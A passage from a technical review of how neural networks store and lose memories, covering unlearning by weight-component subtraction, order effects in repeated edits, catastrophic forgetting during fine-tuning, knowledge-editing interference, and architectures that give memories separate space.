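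Privacy was the filter's main weakness. The privacy tests try to tell the edited model's scores on the removed texts from the comparison model's scores. The AUC is the chance that a random score from one model ranks above a random score from the other, so 0.5 means that the test does no better than guessing. The benchmark converts it into

privacy = 1 − 2|AUC − 0.5|

With adapted strengths, the filter scored between 0.48 and 0.77 on the four tests, meaning its AUCs were 0.12 to 0.26 away from 0.5. AltPO's AUCs were within about 0.03 of 0.5.

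A model can fail these tests by retaining too much of the removed texts or by performing unusually badly on them. The privacy score doesn't distinguish the two, but the second is a plausible risk here because the filter is designed to produce zero response to the target, rather than the response of a model that never saw it. On another measure, how strongly each model favours correct answers over wrong ones, the two models did not differ significantly (p ≈ 0.86).

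### Query, key and gate matrices

Kwon and colleagues set the strength for each weight matrix according to the size of its component relative to the whole matrix. The largest relative sizes were in the query and key matrices, which determine which earlier words the model attends to, and in the gate matrices of the feed-forward blocks. They then edited only some of the matrices:

| Matrices edited | Overall | Utility | Exact memorisation left |
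|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.819 | 0.926 | 0.028 |
| Query, key and gate | 0.819 | 0.928 | 0.076 |
| Query and key | 0.510 | 0.590 | 0.554 |
| All except query, key and gate | 0.238 | 0.968 | 0.505 |

Kwon and colleagues conclude that the query, key and gate matrices are "precisely where the target memory resides". The first two rows do show that editing only these matrices gives the same overall result. Doing so also avoids storing the largest covariance matrices.

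The last row is weaker evidence. The scores for editing all matrices match those of the version with adapted strengths, so this test probably used adapted strengths too. In that case, the remaining matrices received weak edits because their components were relatively small, so it isn't surprising that those edits removed less. Editing these matrices at full strength would be a fairer test.

The pattern of sizes may also predate the memory. In a Llama model, the query, key and value matrices of a layer all receive the same input, so they have the same filter. The gate and up matrices likewise share a filter with each other. Differences in relative size between matrices with the same filter can only come from the weights, and most of their structure comes from pretraining. Repeating the measurement with the pretrained weights would show how much of the pattern existed before the model learned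 about the authors.

### What clean removal shows about storage

Removing one memory cleanly doesn't show that the network stored it separately. In the earlier example with two keys, both memories used the same weights, but the filter could still remove one without affecting the other.

Clean removal of "cat" does show that cat pictures produce somewhat different activations from other pictures, which is why the removal can be selective. In the terms of the linear memory, the keys are separable, even if the weights are shared. If the CIFAR-10 training images were instead divided at random into ten equal groups, each group would have nearly the same covariance matrix, and the filter would assign it about a tenth of the response in every direction. Subtracting one group's component would then weaken the responses to all ten groups about equally.

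Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that a component is not a record of learning. The example code published with their software calculates a component of an untrained network, using random numbers as inputs, and then removes it.

TOFU offers a way to test how much of a component comes from learning the target. Since the authors are invented, everything the model knows about them must lie in the change that fine-tuning made. The full weights after fine-tuning are W = W_pre + ΔW, where W_pre is the pretrained matrix and ΔW is the change. Multiplying both parts by the filter P gives

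W⁺ = W_pre P + ΔW P

The first part uses weights that the model had before training on information about the authors. When Kwon and colleagues subtracted only the second part, the overall score fell from 0.818 to 0.446, and the share of exact memorisation remaining rose from 0.028 to 0.617. Much of the forgetting therefore depended on the first part. The successful edit seems to have worked largely by weakening the model's general response to questions of this kind, rather than by removing only what it had learned about the authors.

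Kwon and colleagues attribute the poor result to the cascading dependence between layers. This form of the edit has to be calculated layer by layer, and they consider it too much computation to edit nearly every layer this way.

They did not run the layer-by-layer version, so this explanation remains untested. The edit may also have been too weak. If the removed authors account for a tenth of the activity along some direction, the filter subtracts only a tenth of the fine-tuning change there. The high level of remaining memorisation is consistent with this. Task arithmetic also ignores the dependence between layers, yet it reduced exact memorisation to 0.128, but utility fell sharply. Its results came from a search over strengths of up to 20, whereas Kwon and colleagues report no such search for the fine-tuning change.

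### The missing injection test

Kwon and colleagues say that their components satisfy all four tests for a memory trace, including sufficiency, but they report no experiment that injects a component into a network without the memory. In all their tests on classifiers and the language model, they remove components.

In an experiment with an image generator trained on faces, subtracting the component for glasses gradually removed glasses from the pictures, and adding it made the glasses more pronounced. This shows that the component influences glasses in both directions, but not that it is enough on its own to produce them, because the network had already learned to draw glasses.

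An injection test would be easiest in the TOFU model. Adding ΔW P to the pretrained weights should enable the model to answer questions about the chosen authors and not about the others. An image classifier is a harder case, because a network trained separately on the other nine classes would use its neurons differently, and a component from one network might not work in another. Three further controls would help to interpret the removal results:

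- Subtract only W_pre P. If this removes the answers about as well as the full edit, the edit mostly suppresses older processing.
- Subtract random changes of the same size from the same matrices, to see how much damage any edit of that size does.
- Apply the filter to a network in which researchers already know the location of a memory.

Such controls are needed because, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* pointed out, a successful edit in one place doesn't rule out an equally successful one elsewhere. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edit at a given place in a language model. They found a case where the best edits at random places worked as well as retraining the whole model for the same behaviour. They conclude that a successful local edit is little or no evidence that the behaviour is encoded there.

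In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models in which they knew where particular information was stored. They continued training language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and let each group's details update only its own random 5% of the weights eligible for this training. They marked three groups to be forgotten and three to be kept.

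Existing unlearning methods removed the answers well but changed many of the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. When the researchers gave a simple gradient method the correct locations, it erased the details much more durably. The location of an edit can therefore matter even when it isn't apparent from the model's immediate answers. But these models were built to keep the groups apart, and ordinary training may not confine a memory to particular weights.

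### Removing facts one after another

Deletion requests may arrive one at a time, so a model may need several edits. Kwon and colleagues calculate all components from the original network, so the order of subtraction makes no difference. They also hypothesize that combinations of memories reach the same state whatever the order of learning, but they did not test repeated edits. Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, used their software to compare calculating every component from the original model with recalculating the next component after each removal.

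Some difference is predictable from the algebra, even in a single layer with unchanged inputs. For two memories A and B with filters P_A and P_B, the two procedures at full strength leave

calculated once: W(I − P_A − P_B)

recalculated: W(I − P_A)(I − P_B)

where I is the identity matrix. They differ by W P_A P_B. In the earlier example with the filters diag(0.8, 0.2) and diag(0.2, 0.8), subtracting both components at once leaves nothing, while recalculating leaves 16% of the weight in each direction. The order matters if P_A P_B differs from P_B P_A. Both products are zero when the filters separate the two memories exactly, so overlap between memories is what makes these effects possible.

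Schessl tested three models with 0.5 to 1.1 billion parameters on six facts, including the locations of the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre and the Colosseum, and the organ that produces insulin. All edits used α = 0.6, the best uniform strength on TOFU. One test removed the facts about the Eiffel Tower, the Colosseum and insulin in sequence. Separate tests removed a related pair of facts (the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre) and an unrelated pair (the Eiffel Tower and the inventor of Python) in both orders. The table gives the distance between the weights produced by the two orders as a share of the size of the edit.

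| Model | Calculated once or recalculated | Order, related pair | Order, unrelated pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71% | 100% | 58% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 64% | 91% | 47% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 61% | 81% | 68% |

The order in which two facts were removed could also change the damage to a third. In Qwen3-0.6B, removing the facts about the two Paris landmarks in one order left a loss of 0.85 nats on the Colosseum fact, equivalent to a probability of about 43% for each correct token. In the other order, the loss was 6.50 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 0.15%.

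Later edits also kept changing the internal activity for facts that Schessl had not removed. In Qwen2-0.5B, the shift in the input covariances for the Louvre grew from 1.24 to 2.45 times the size of the original matrices over the sequence of edits. This supports the concern that a filter calculated for the original network no longer fits once other layers change.

Even single removals were not always selective. Removing the Eiffel Tower from Qwen3-0.6B raised the loss by 1.57 nats on the Louvre, 0.76 on Berlin's Brandenburg Gate and close to zero on insulin, a pattern much like the one in CIFAR-100. In Qwen2-0.5B, the same removal raised the loss by 8.5 nats on the Colosseum but only 3.8 on the Louvre.

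These edits were unusually large. Removing three facts changed the weights by about a third of their size in two models and by 81% in Qwen2-0.5B. Schessl calculated the components from only four sentences per fact and ten neutral sentences, whereas the TOFU experiment used about a million tokens. The filter can only protect directions that its reference inputs use, and a few dozen sentences probably leave most directions unprotected. A larger reference set might therefore reduce the collateral damage and the order effects.

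Schessl also notes that the experiment used few facts and only one edit strength, wasn't repeated with different seeds, and left the Llama model out of the TOFU tests. TinyLlama is a poor test of behaviour because it had barely learned the Eiffel Tower fact before any edit. The experiment shows that repeated, recalculated edits can depend on their order, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be with a well-chosen reference set.

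A developer can avoid the problem simply by keeping the original weights and, for each new request, calculating one combined edit from them. But those weights still contain the deleted information, so keeping them may defeat the purpose of deleting it.

### Removed knowledge can return

In Schessl's tests, some removed facts became slightly more accessible after later edits to other facts. The clearest case was the Eiffel Tower in Qwen2-0.5B:

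| Stage | Loss in nats | Equivalent probability per correct token |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.05 | 95% |
| After removing the Eiffel Tower | 8.91 | 1 in 7,400 |
| After also removing the Colosseum | 5.21 | 1 in 180 |
| After also removing insulin | 4.85 | 1 in 130 |

The probability rose more than fiftyfold but was still below 1%, so the model had not recovered the fact in any useful sense. Schessl is right, though, that the result of a check made after one edit may no longer hold after the next.

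Further training is a more serious threat to removal. Boglioni and colleagues cite several studies in which models relearned supposedly removed knowledge, and others in which attacks extracted it without retraining. They take this as evidence that the unlearning had hidden the knowledge instead of erasing it. Any model can learn a fact from training data that contain it, so relearning is informative only when compared with a model that never had the knowledge. If the edited model learns it much faster than that model, or recovers it from training on other facts, some of the memory probably remained.

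Kwon and colleagues report no relearning test. Their edit could well leave traces, because it subtracts a filtered part of the full weights. Where the target shares directions with the reference set, much of the fine-tuning change stays in place. Further training could then restore the model's response to the suppressed inputs without reteaching every answer.

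## How new memories damage old ones

Further training can bring back a memory that researchers removed, but because memories share weights, it can also damage ones they meant to keep.

### One write and one old memory

Suppose a weight matrix W returns the value Wk for an old key k, and training now has to store a new pair, k′ and v′. Both keys have length 1. The smallest change to W that makes the new key return v′ is

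Δ = (v′ − Wk′)k′ᵀ

This changes the old key's output by

Δk = (v′ − Wk′)(k′·k)

The damage to an old memory is the correction that the new memory needed multiplied by the overlap between the two memories' keys. With an overlap of 0.1, a tenth of the correction also applies to the old memory. If the keys are at right angles, the overlap is zero and the old memory is unaffected.

Ordinary training behaves in a similar way. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, show that one step of gradient descent on a new fact changes a linear memory by

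ΔW = η(u − ū)k′ᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, u is the vector for the correct answer, and ū is the average of all answer vectors, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each answer. As the model learns the fact, ū approaches u and the changes shrink.

A model keeps an old answer until the accumulated changes exceed that answer's margin. Suppose a model scores Italy at 1.0 and Greece at 0.4 when asked which country Milan is in, so the margin is 0.6. Fine-tuning then teaches it about invented towns. Each new fact changes the gap between the Greece and Italy scores by 1 for the new town, and by 1 times the overlap for Milan.

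| Overlap with Milan's key | Shift per new fact | Facts needed to erase the margin if all favour Greece | Facts before a typical shift equals the margin if directions are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 6 | 36 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 60 | 3,600 |

In the last column, the shifts partly cancel, so their typical total grows only with the square root of the number of facts. When that total equals the margin, Greece scores higher than Italy in about one case in six.

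Kaplan and colleagues derive a similar rule. They add up the squared overlaps between an old key and all M new keys to get S = Σρ². The chance of losing the old fact then depends on

m / (η√(S/d))

where m is the margin and d is the dimension of the vectors. The lower this ratio, the more likely the loss. The formula rests on a rough normal approximation, so they use it to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much.

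### New facts and lost facts

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described an extreme case in 1989. They trained a small network on addition problems involving the number one, then on problems involving two, and it quickly lost the first set while learning the second. They called this catastrophic interference, and many researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. The second round of training repeated only two of the earlier problems, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, so it did little to correct the damage to the rest.

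Kaplan and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models. They asked a model simple questions, such as which country a place is in or what language a work is written in, 20 times each with different examples in the prompt. A fact counted as known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on known facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

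Accuracy on those other facts peaked at 93% in Qwen2.5-1.5B while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%, so the new facts caused the drop, not fine-tuning itself. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern with smaller losses.

Key overlap is one possible explanation. Two others are that the new facts used up the model's capacity, and that the training taught it to answer whether or not it had learned the answer. To distinguish between these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

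The model learned both kinds completely, but learning a million name-like places lowered its accuracy on known facts by 39 percentage points, while learning a million identifiers lowered it by about 4. A lack of capacity alone doesn't explain this gap, since it should have caused similar damage in both cases. Replacing the countries with invented or random names had little effect, so the damage depended much more on the keys than on the answers.

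Another test varied the overlap in steps by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of random identifiers. The similarity in the table is the average cosine similarity to real cities in the model's last layer, measured before any fine-tuning.

| Invented places (10,000 facts) | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
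| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Names made from real pieces | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The overlap account predicts this order. However, the formula fails when we use these similarities to compare datasets of different sizes. S is about 200,000 for a million identifiers (1,000,000 × 0.45²) and about 5,000 for 10,000 name-like places. The identifiers should have done more damage, but they did less than half as much. Much of the similarity of 0.45 may come from a component that all inputs share, and the known facts in the training data could have corrected any damage along it. Raw cosine similarity therefore ranks these four groups correctly but doesn't measure the harmful overlap.

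The evidence about margins is indirect. Facts that the model got right only with some prompts presumably had smaller margins, and accuracy on them fell 21 points, compared with 13 for reliably known facts. The pattern was different for the least accessible facts, which the model initially got right about 16% of the time. Training on known facts alone cut that to about 4%, while training that included new facts left it at 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practising only well-known facts makes weakly known ones harder to recall, which is a different mechanism from crosstalk between new and old keys.

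### Limiting changes in the output

The most effective remedy that still let the model learn the new facts was self-distillation, which works as follows:

1. Train the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learns the question format.
2. Keep a frozen copy of the model at that point.
3. Continue training on both known and new facts, with a penalty whenever the model's predicted probabilities move away from those of the frozen copy.

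The table compares this with other methods, each at its best setting.

| Method | Accuracy on other known facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Penalty on moving away from earlier weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Stronger penalty on weights that matter for known facts (EWC) | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| Low-rank updates (LoRA) | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
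| Train only the attention layers | 93.1% | 1.0% |

Training only the attention layers protected old facts because the model learned almost no new ones. This method suits teaching a format or a style.

A penalty on the weights limits the size of an update regardless of which old keys it overlaps with. The penalty in self-distillation instead acts on the scores that determine which answer the model gives. In the experiment with 10,000 name-like places, applying this penalty to only the 76 most probable tokens kept the loss to about 3 points, compared with about 10 points when it was applied to 76 random tokens, the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

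Self-distillation also helped with more typical training data. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below the peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points below with self-distillation. That test used only 229 facts.

The formula treats keys as fixed, but they come from earlier layers, which training also changes. In the experiment with invented places, the internal representations of known places moved by a cosine distance of about 5% while the model learned the question format. The distance then rose to about 11% with name-like places, but stayed near 5% with identifiers or self-distillation. Some of the forgetting may therefore come from changes in the old keys, not just from new outer products in a later matrix.

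### Features that overlap or fade

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe how further training changes the directions that represent features. They measure how much of a layer's space a feature has to itself by its allocated capacity:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ(φᵢ·φⱼ)²

Here φᵢ is the vector for feature i, and the sum runs over all features, including i. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. In the earlier pentagon of five features in two dimensions, each has a capacity of 1/2.5 = 0.4.

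New training can damage a feature in three ways:

- **Overlap:** its vector turns towards those of other features, which lowers its capacity.
- **Fading:** its vector gets shorter while others overlap with it. Halving one vector in the pentagon cuts that feature's capacity from 0.4 to 0.14.
- **Misaligned readout:** its vector moves, but later layers still read the old direction.

Retraining the later layers can repair a misaligned readout if the feature has kept its full capacity, but it can't restore capacity that an earlier layer has lost.

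In a simplified linear model, Masip and colleagues show that learning a new task moves each active feature along the directions that the new task reads. Features that the new task never activates do not move in this way, although a training penalty on large weights can still shrink them. The damage is greatest when two tasks activate the same features but use them in conflicting ways. This fits earlier findings that moderately similar tasks interfere more than very similar or very different ones.

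In a layer with m dimensions, a new task with p independent readouts leaves m − p directions at right angles to all of them. In simulations where tasks shared active features, adding readouts or layers increased forgetting.

Masip and colleagues then trained a vision transformer on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, one pair at a time, with a separate output layer for each pair. They tracked its features with a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that matches features across successive versions of a model. Overlap between features hardly changed as accuracy on earlier pairs fell, but important features faded. New readouts aimed at the features' current directions restored accuracy for the first pair but barely helped the others, so misalignment between readouts and features was not the main problem. Overlap was higher when the network had to tell all the classes apart. Masip and colleagues call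 the results preliminary, partly because crosscoder features only approximate those the network uses.

In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse features are easier to forget. They trained small networks on a series of tasks built from known artificial features, mixing in some examples from earlier tasks (replay). In two versions, the networks had to compress 50 features into nine or five dimensions. They measured a feature's strength by the length of its vector and counted a fall in strength as forgetting.

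Sparser features overlapped more, as in the toy model of superposition, but they also tended to have longer vectors. Features that were both weak and heavily overlapped lost the most, while strong features stayed fairly stable despite the overlap. Sparsity therefore had opposing effects on retention. The pattern resembles the role of the margin for facts, but Wasilewski and colleagues measured the strength of features, not whether the network could still answer correctly. The equation they fitted to the changes in strength varied between runs. Their tasks also shared no features, which removes the conflict that Masip and colleagues found most harmful.

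### Why repeated edits add up

Editors such as ROME and MEMIT write facts directly into a matrix and try to limit the effect on other keys. Even so, a model can become unusable after dozens or hundreds of successive edits. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, investigated the cause by applying ROME's formula repeatedly. After n edits, the output for an old key kⱼ has changed by

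Σᵢ p(kᵢ, kⱼ)δᵢ, where p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ

The vector δᵢ is the correction that edit i makes to the output for its own key, and C is the covariance matrix of ordinary keys. The coefficient p is the share of that correction that the edit also adds to the output for kⱼ. It measures the overlap between the two keys after whitening, which rescales the directions so that ordinary keys vary equally along all of them. For example, if C is diag(1, 4), p is 0.6 for the perpendicular keys (1, 1) and (1, −1), and 0 for (1, 1) and (1, −4), which are not perpendicular.

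Each edit can affect the model's original facts and any facts edited earlier, so early edits are damaged more than late ones. Hu and colleagues found whitened overlap in every layer of the models they examined, including several Llama and Pythia models. The value of p was near zero for most pairs of facts but much larger for a few. Larger models had less overlap.

They conclude that this overlap is the fundamental reason for the failure, and that the interference grows linearly without limit. But linear growth requires the changes to keep pointing the same way. If they point in unrelated directions, as the average p of zero makes plausible, their total grows with the square root of the number of edits. With a typical change of 0.02 per edit, 100 edits would then add up to 0.2, compared with 2 under linear growth.

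Part of the damage also comes from the analysed formula, which keeps C fixed and so never adds edited facts to the keys it protects. If C covered exactly the stored keys, and those keys were linearly independent, p would be zero for every pair, however similar the keys were before whitening. Overlap after whitening therefore means there are more keys than the layer has dimensions, or C does not match the keys.

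### How much room a null space leaves

Instead of only penalising changes to old outputs, *AlphaEdit* removes the part of an update that would affect old keys. Suppose the old key is (1, 0) and the new one is (0.6, 0.8). The projection keeps only the new key's second coordinate, which leaves (0, 0.8). To produce the full correction δ, the update must be

Δ = δ(0, 1.25)

This gives zero for the old key and δ × 1.25 × 0.8 = δ for the new one. Once both keys are protected, no direction is left for storing a third.

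If a layer has d inputs and the old keys span r independent directions, an editor can add at most d − r independent keys without changing the layer's output for any key already stored. With 1,000 inputs and old keys that span 900 directions, the limit is 100 new keys. If a new key lies within the old keys' span, the editor can't change the output for it without also changing the output for at least one old key.

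Edits become disruptive before the unprotected directions run out. If only a tenth of a new key's length lies outside the protected directions, the update has to be ten times as large as one without protection. This larger update strongly affects any unprotected input that points in the same direction.

Real models rarely have an exact null space, so the method treats weakly used directions as free. AlphaEdit also protects earlier edits with a penalty instead of a strict ban:

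‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

Here P is the projection, K₁ and V₁ are the new keys and their required values, and K_p contains the keys of earlier edits. The last term penalizes changes to those edits but doesn't prevent them, so the method has no fixed limit on the number of edits. As edits fill the available directions, storing new facts accurately comes at the expense of accuracy on earlier ones.

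After 2,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, AlphaEdit's success rate was 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. On leaving other facts unchanged, AlphaEdit scored 67.9 and MEMIT 51.6, while the unedited model scored 89.5. AlphaEdit's projection reduced the interference, but much of it remained.

### Similar keys also help learning

The overlap that damages old memories also lets a network apply what it has learned to new inputs. Suppose a network learns to label one photograph "cat", and a second photograph's key has an overlap of 0.6 with the first's. The second photograph then receives 60% of the correction made for the first. This helps if the second photograph also shows a cat, but does harm if it shows a fox. If all keys were at right angles, the network would have to learn every photograph separately.

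In *The Price of Meaning*, Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) argue that a memory cannot have the benefits of being organised by meaning without interference. In one test, they made 500 text vectors lie at right angles to one another. This removed the interference, but it also removed all information about which texts were similar, and searches for a text's nearest neighbour were never correct. Keyword search was also immune to interference, but agreed with search by meaning on only 15.5% of queries.

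Their theory covers systems that choose a memory by a score based on a dot product. It assumes that the system has learned an optimal code for meaning within a limited budget, and that meanings vary in a finite number of directions. Any neighbourhood around a memory then has some chance μ of receiving each new item. After Λ arrivals, the share of memories retained is

R = exp(−μΛ)

If μ is 1 in 10,000, 37% of memories survive the addition of 10,000 new ones, and fewer than 1% survive 50,000. The theorem also covers false recall. If every studied item scores above a threshold, any weighted average of those items does too, so the network accepts a related item that equals such an average even though it was never stored.

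Ray Barman and colleagues looked for the same effect in the weights of Qwen2.5-7B by asking it 14,267 factual questions from the PopQA collection. For each question, they used a separate model to count similar sentences in a sample from Wikipedia.

| Similar sentences | Qwen's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | 1.000 |
| 50–200 | 0.257 |
| 200–500 | 0.170 |
| More than 1,000 | 0.113 |

The paper calls this interference in the model's weights, but its test can't establish that because it didn't involve adding facts and measuring what happened to old ones. The count is based on similarity as measured by another model and a sample of 20,000 sentences, not on Qwen's keys or its training data. Questions in crowded areas may also be harder for other reasons, such as asking about obscure people. The paper doesn't report how many questions fell in each group, and a perfect score in one group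 compared with 26% in another suggests that the first group may have been very small.

### Is the damage unavoidable?

The theorem depends on strong assumptions about what counts as forgetting. In its formula, R is the chance that no competitor has arrived in a memory's neighbourhood, so a single arrival counts as a loss. But in a linear memory, a similar key reduces the margin without necessarily changing the answer. The theorem also fixes the size of the neighbourhood, whereas a network can learn during training to separate two subjects it has confused.

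The theory also assumes that only meaning helps find the right memory. For many facts, the exact name matters more. Milan and Turin are similar in most respects, but a model needs to distinguish them to retrieve the name of the river that runs through Turin.

Ray Barman and colleagues also argue that adding dimensions doesn't help, because language uses so few of them. By their measure, Qwen's internal representations effectively use about 18 of their 3,584 dimensions. But this measure counts mainly the directions with the most variation. Giorlandino and colleagues showed that uneven variation needn't reduce the capacity of linear memories, because a trained matrix can amplify the weaker directions. Doing so also amplifies the noise in those directions.

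Overlap alone therefore doesn't make damage unavoidable. A matrix can return exact values for two keys with an overlap of 0.6 if training fits both together. Damage occurs when training adds a new memory without correcting its effect on the old ones. Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *Attention Is Not Retention*, make a similar argument about systems that add facts to shared weights while in use. They report that recall can collapse after as few as five facts when the keys' average similarity is above 0.6. But they explicitly exempt facts that language models learn slowly during pretraining, the kind measured in the Qwen test.

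The best experimental reply comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who conclude that lost facts are "not an inevitable cost of factual learning". Self-distillation cut the loss from about 15 points to 2 with almost no effect on how many new facts the model learned. This doesn't refute the theorem, since Ray Barman and colleagues claim only that some interference must exist, not that it must be large. A network of fixed size also can't keep storing new, unrelated facts forever, whether or not their keys are similar. But the experiment shows that overlap doesn't have to cause severe damage at that scale. The tests of self-distillation on separate facts added at most about 10,000 new ones, so they don't show whether it would work with a million, where ordinary fine-tuning caused a 39-point loss.

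## Designs that give memories separate space

Self-distillation limits the damage from overlapping memories. Some designs reduce the overlap itself by giving each memory its own key, neurons or table rows. These designs assign each memory a place before the network learns it, whereas null-space updates find unused directions in a trained network.

### A context key for each task

Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, store several models in one set of weights. A memory here is everything a network learns for one task. Each task k has a context vector cₖ, a random list of +1s and −1s with one entry for each input to a layer. The layer multiplies its inputs by these signs before applying the shared weights:

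y = W(cₖ ⊙ x)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. If Wᵢ is the matrix that task i would use on its own, and Cᵢ is the diagonal matrix with the signs cᵢ on its diagonal, the shared matrix is

W = W₁C₁ + W₂C₂ + … + W_K C_K

Reading it with the context for task k gives

W Cₖx = Wₖx + the sum, over every other task i, of WᵢCᵢCₖx

For task k, each sign times itself is 1, which restores the original model. For any other task, CᵢCₖ is a new random pattern of signs, so contributions that used to add up now mostly cancel.

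Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each contributing 0.001, so that its response is 1. With the wrong signs, about half the contributions become negative, and the total is typically around 0.03 in size. If 49 other models respond equally strongly, their combined noise is about 0.22. For the same correct response of 1, the noise would be about 0.62 with 128 inputs and 0.15 with 2,048. These estimates assume that the correct contributions mostly have the same sign. If the correct response is a small difference between large positive and negative contributions, the noise can be as large as the signal.

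Context vectors also protect old memories during training. If two tasks receive the same 1,000 inputs of equal size, using different random signs for each task reduces the overlap between their keys from 1 to about 0.03, so new learning does less damage to old memories.

Cheung and colleagues trained networks on 50 versions of MNIST in sequence, each with its pixels shuffled differently. Average accuracy on the last ten versions was 61.8% with ordinary training and 97.6% with random signs. EWC, the penalty on changing important weights, had reached 97.0% in earlier work, so the advantage over existing methods was small. Larger networks forgot less, as the noise estimate predicts. With 2,048 units in each hidden layer, accuracy on the first version hardly changed while the network learned the other 49.

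Shuffled pixels are a favourable test because the tasks share few visual features. In a more realistic test, a ResNet-18 learned CIFAR-10 and then four sets of ten classes from CIFAR-100. It lost little accuracy on CIFAR-10, even though all five tasks used the same output layer.

A layer with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 extra plus or minus signs per task. Random rotations separated tasks slightly better in small networks, but each rotation would need a million numbers, as many as a separate layer with 1,000 outputs. With either method, someone has to specify which task the network is doing.

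### How much interference remains

In *Superposed Latent Autoencoder*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to stored images. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. Zhao and colleagues make each code K times as long, transform it with a random key, and add K of these codes together, so the average storage per image stays the same.

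Reversing one image's key restores its code exactly but leaves scrambled versions of the others. Scrambling doesn't shorten the codes, so with eight of equal length, the interference is typically √7, or about 2.6, times as long as the wanted code. It is spread over many directions, like the crosstalk in the linear memory with 10,000 associations. But reconstructing an image requires recovering the whole code, not just choosing an item from a list, so even interference that is weak in each direction damages the result. A trained recovery network removes some of this interference.

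To measure what remains, Zhao and colleagues compared three autoencoders: one that stores short codes separately, one that stores long codes separately, and one that adds long codes together. The table shows median results over 45 combinations of dataset and code size. All errors are relative to the error with short codes.

| Images added together | Error removed by using longer codes | Error added by sharing storage | Net reduction in error | Cases where sharing was better |
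|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.2% | 38.5% | 7.7% | 73.3% |
| 4 | 79.3% | 69.5% | −3.9% | 35.6% |
| 8 | 88.8% | 91.8% | −12.3% | 24.4% |

The columns show medians, so they don't subtract exactly. Sharing usually helped with two images but hurt with eight, where the extra interference outweighed the benefit of longer codes. The experiment tested compression of a fixed collection of images, not performance on new ones.

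### Neurons reserved for repeated text

Context keys let memories share every weight. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) instead reserves some neurons for text that a language model sees repeatedly, so that developers can remove those neurons after training.

Ghosal and colleagues first tested whether memorised text can be removed after ordinary training. They trained a small model on 100 short stories, each repeated 128 times, and 20,000 stories that appeared once. They then used two existing methods to choose neurons to switch off. Removing the repeated stories damaged the model's general ability more than removing repeated strings of random tokens did. A model can predict much of an ordinary story with the features it uses for all stories, so memorising that story may only require adjusting those features. Switching off the neurons involved then affects other text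 too. They also proved that, in a simplified linear network, gradient descent does not reach the solution that keeps the memory separate.

They then tried to force a separation during training by letting repeated stories update only one group of neurons and all other text update only the rest. The model learned general language less well, because most of its neurons could not learn from the repeated stories. Removing the reserved neurons still caused damage.

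This can happen because the reserved neurons remain active on ordinary text, even though that text doesn't update them. Suppose the correct next word needs a score of 1, and the reserved neurons contribute 0.3. The other neurons then learn to contribute only 0.7, so removing the reserved neurons leaves the score too low. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation.

Memorisation sinks avoid both problems by extending example-tied dropout to language models. In the small experiments, 70% of the neurons in each feed-forward layer were always on, and the other 30% were sinks. Each text had an identifier that switched on the same 30% of the sinks each time that text appeared. There were far fewer sinks than texts, so many texts used the same sinks in different combinations. After training, all the sinks were switched off.

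The shared neurons can learn from every text. What they learn about one text tends to fade as they train on others, but training keeps reinforcing patterns common to many texts. Each sink is off for about 70% of texts, so it has less interference and retains more of what is specific to its own texts. The other neurons also can't depend on a sink that is so often off.

After ordinary training, the loss on the repeated stories was close to zero. With the sinks removed, the loss was about two-thirds that of a model that had not memorised those stories. Performance on new stories was about the same as after ordinary training, and better than after training without the repeated stories.

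Ghosal and colleagues also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. Performance on new stories was about as good as, or better than, when each story appeared only once in training. The separation was useful but incomplete, and the researchers did not test whether an attacker could still extract the repeated text.

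This method requires developers to recognise copies of the same text during training. It still worked when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong identifier, but it worked much less well at 50%. Small models also lost more general ability. Unlike context keys, the identifiers are not needed after training.

### Looking up memories by phrase

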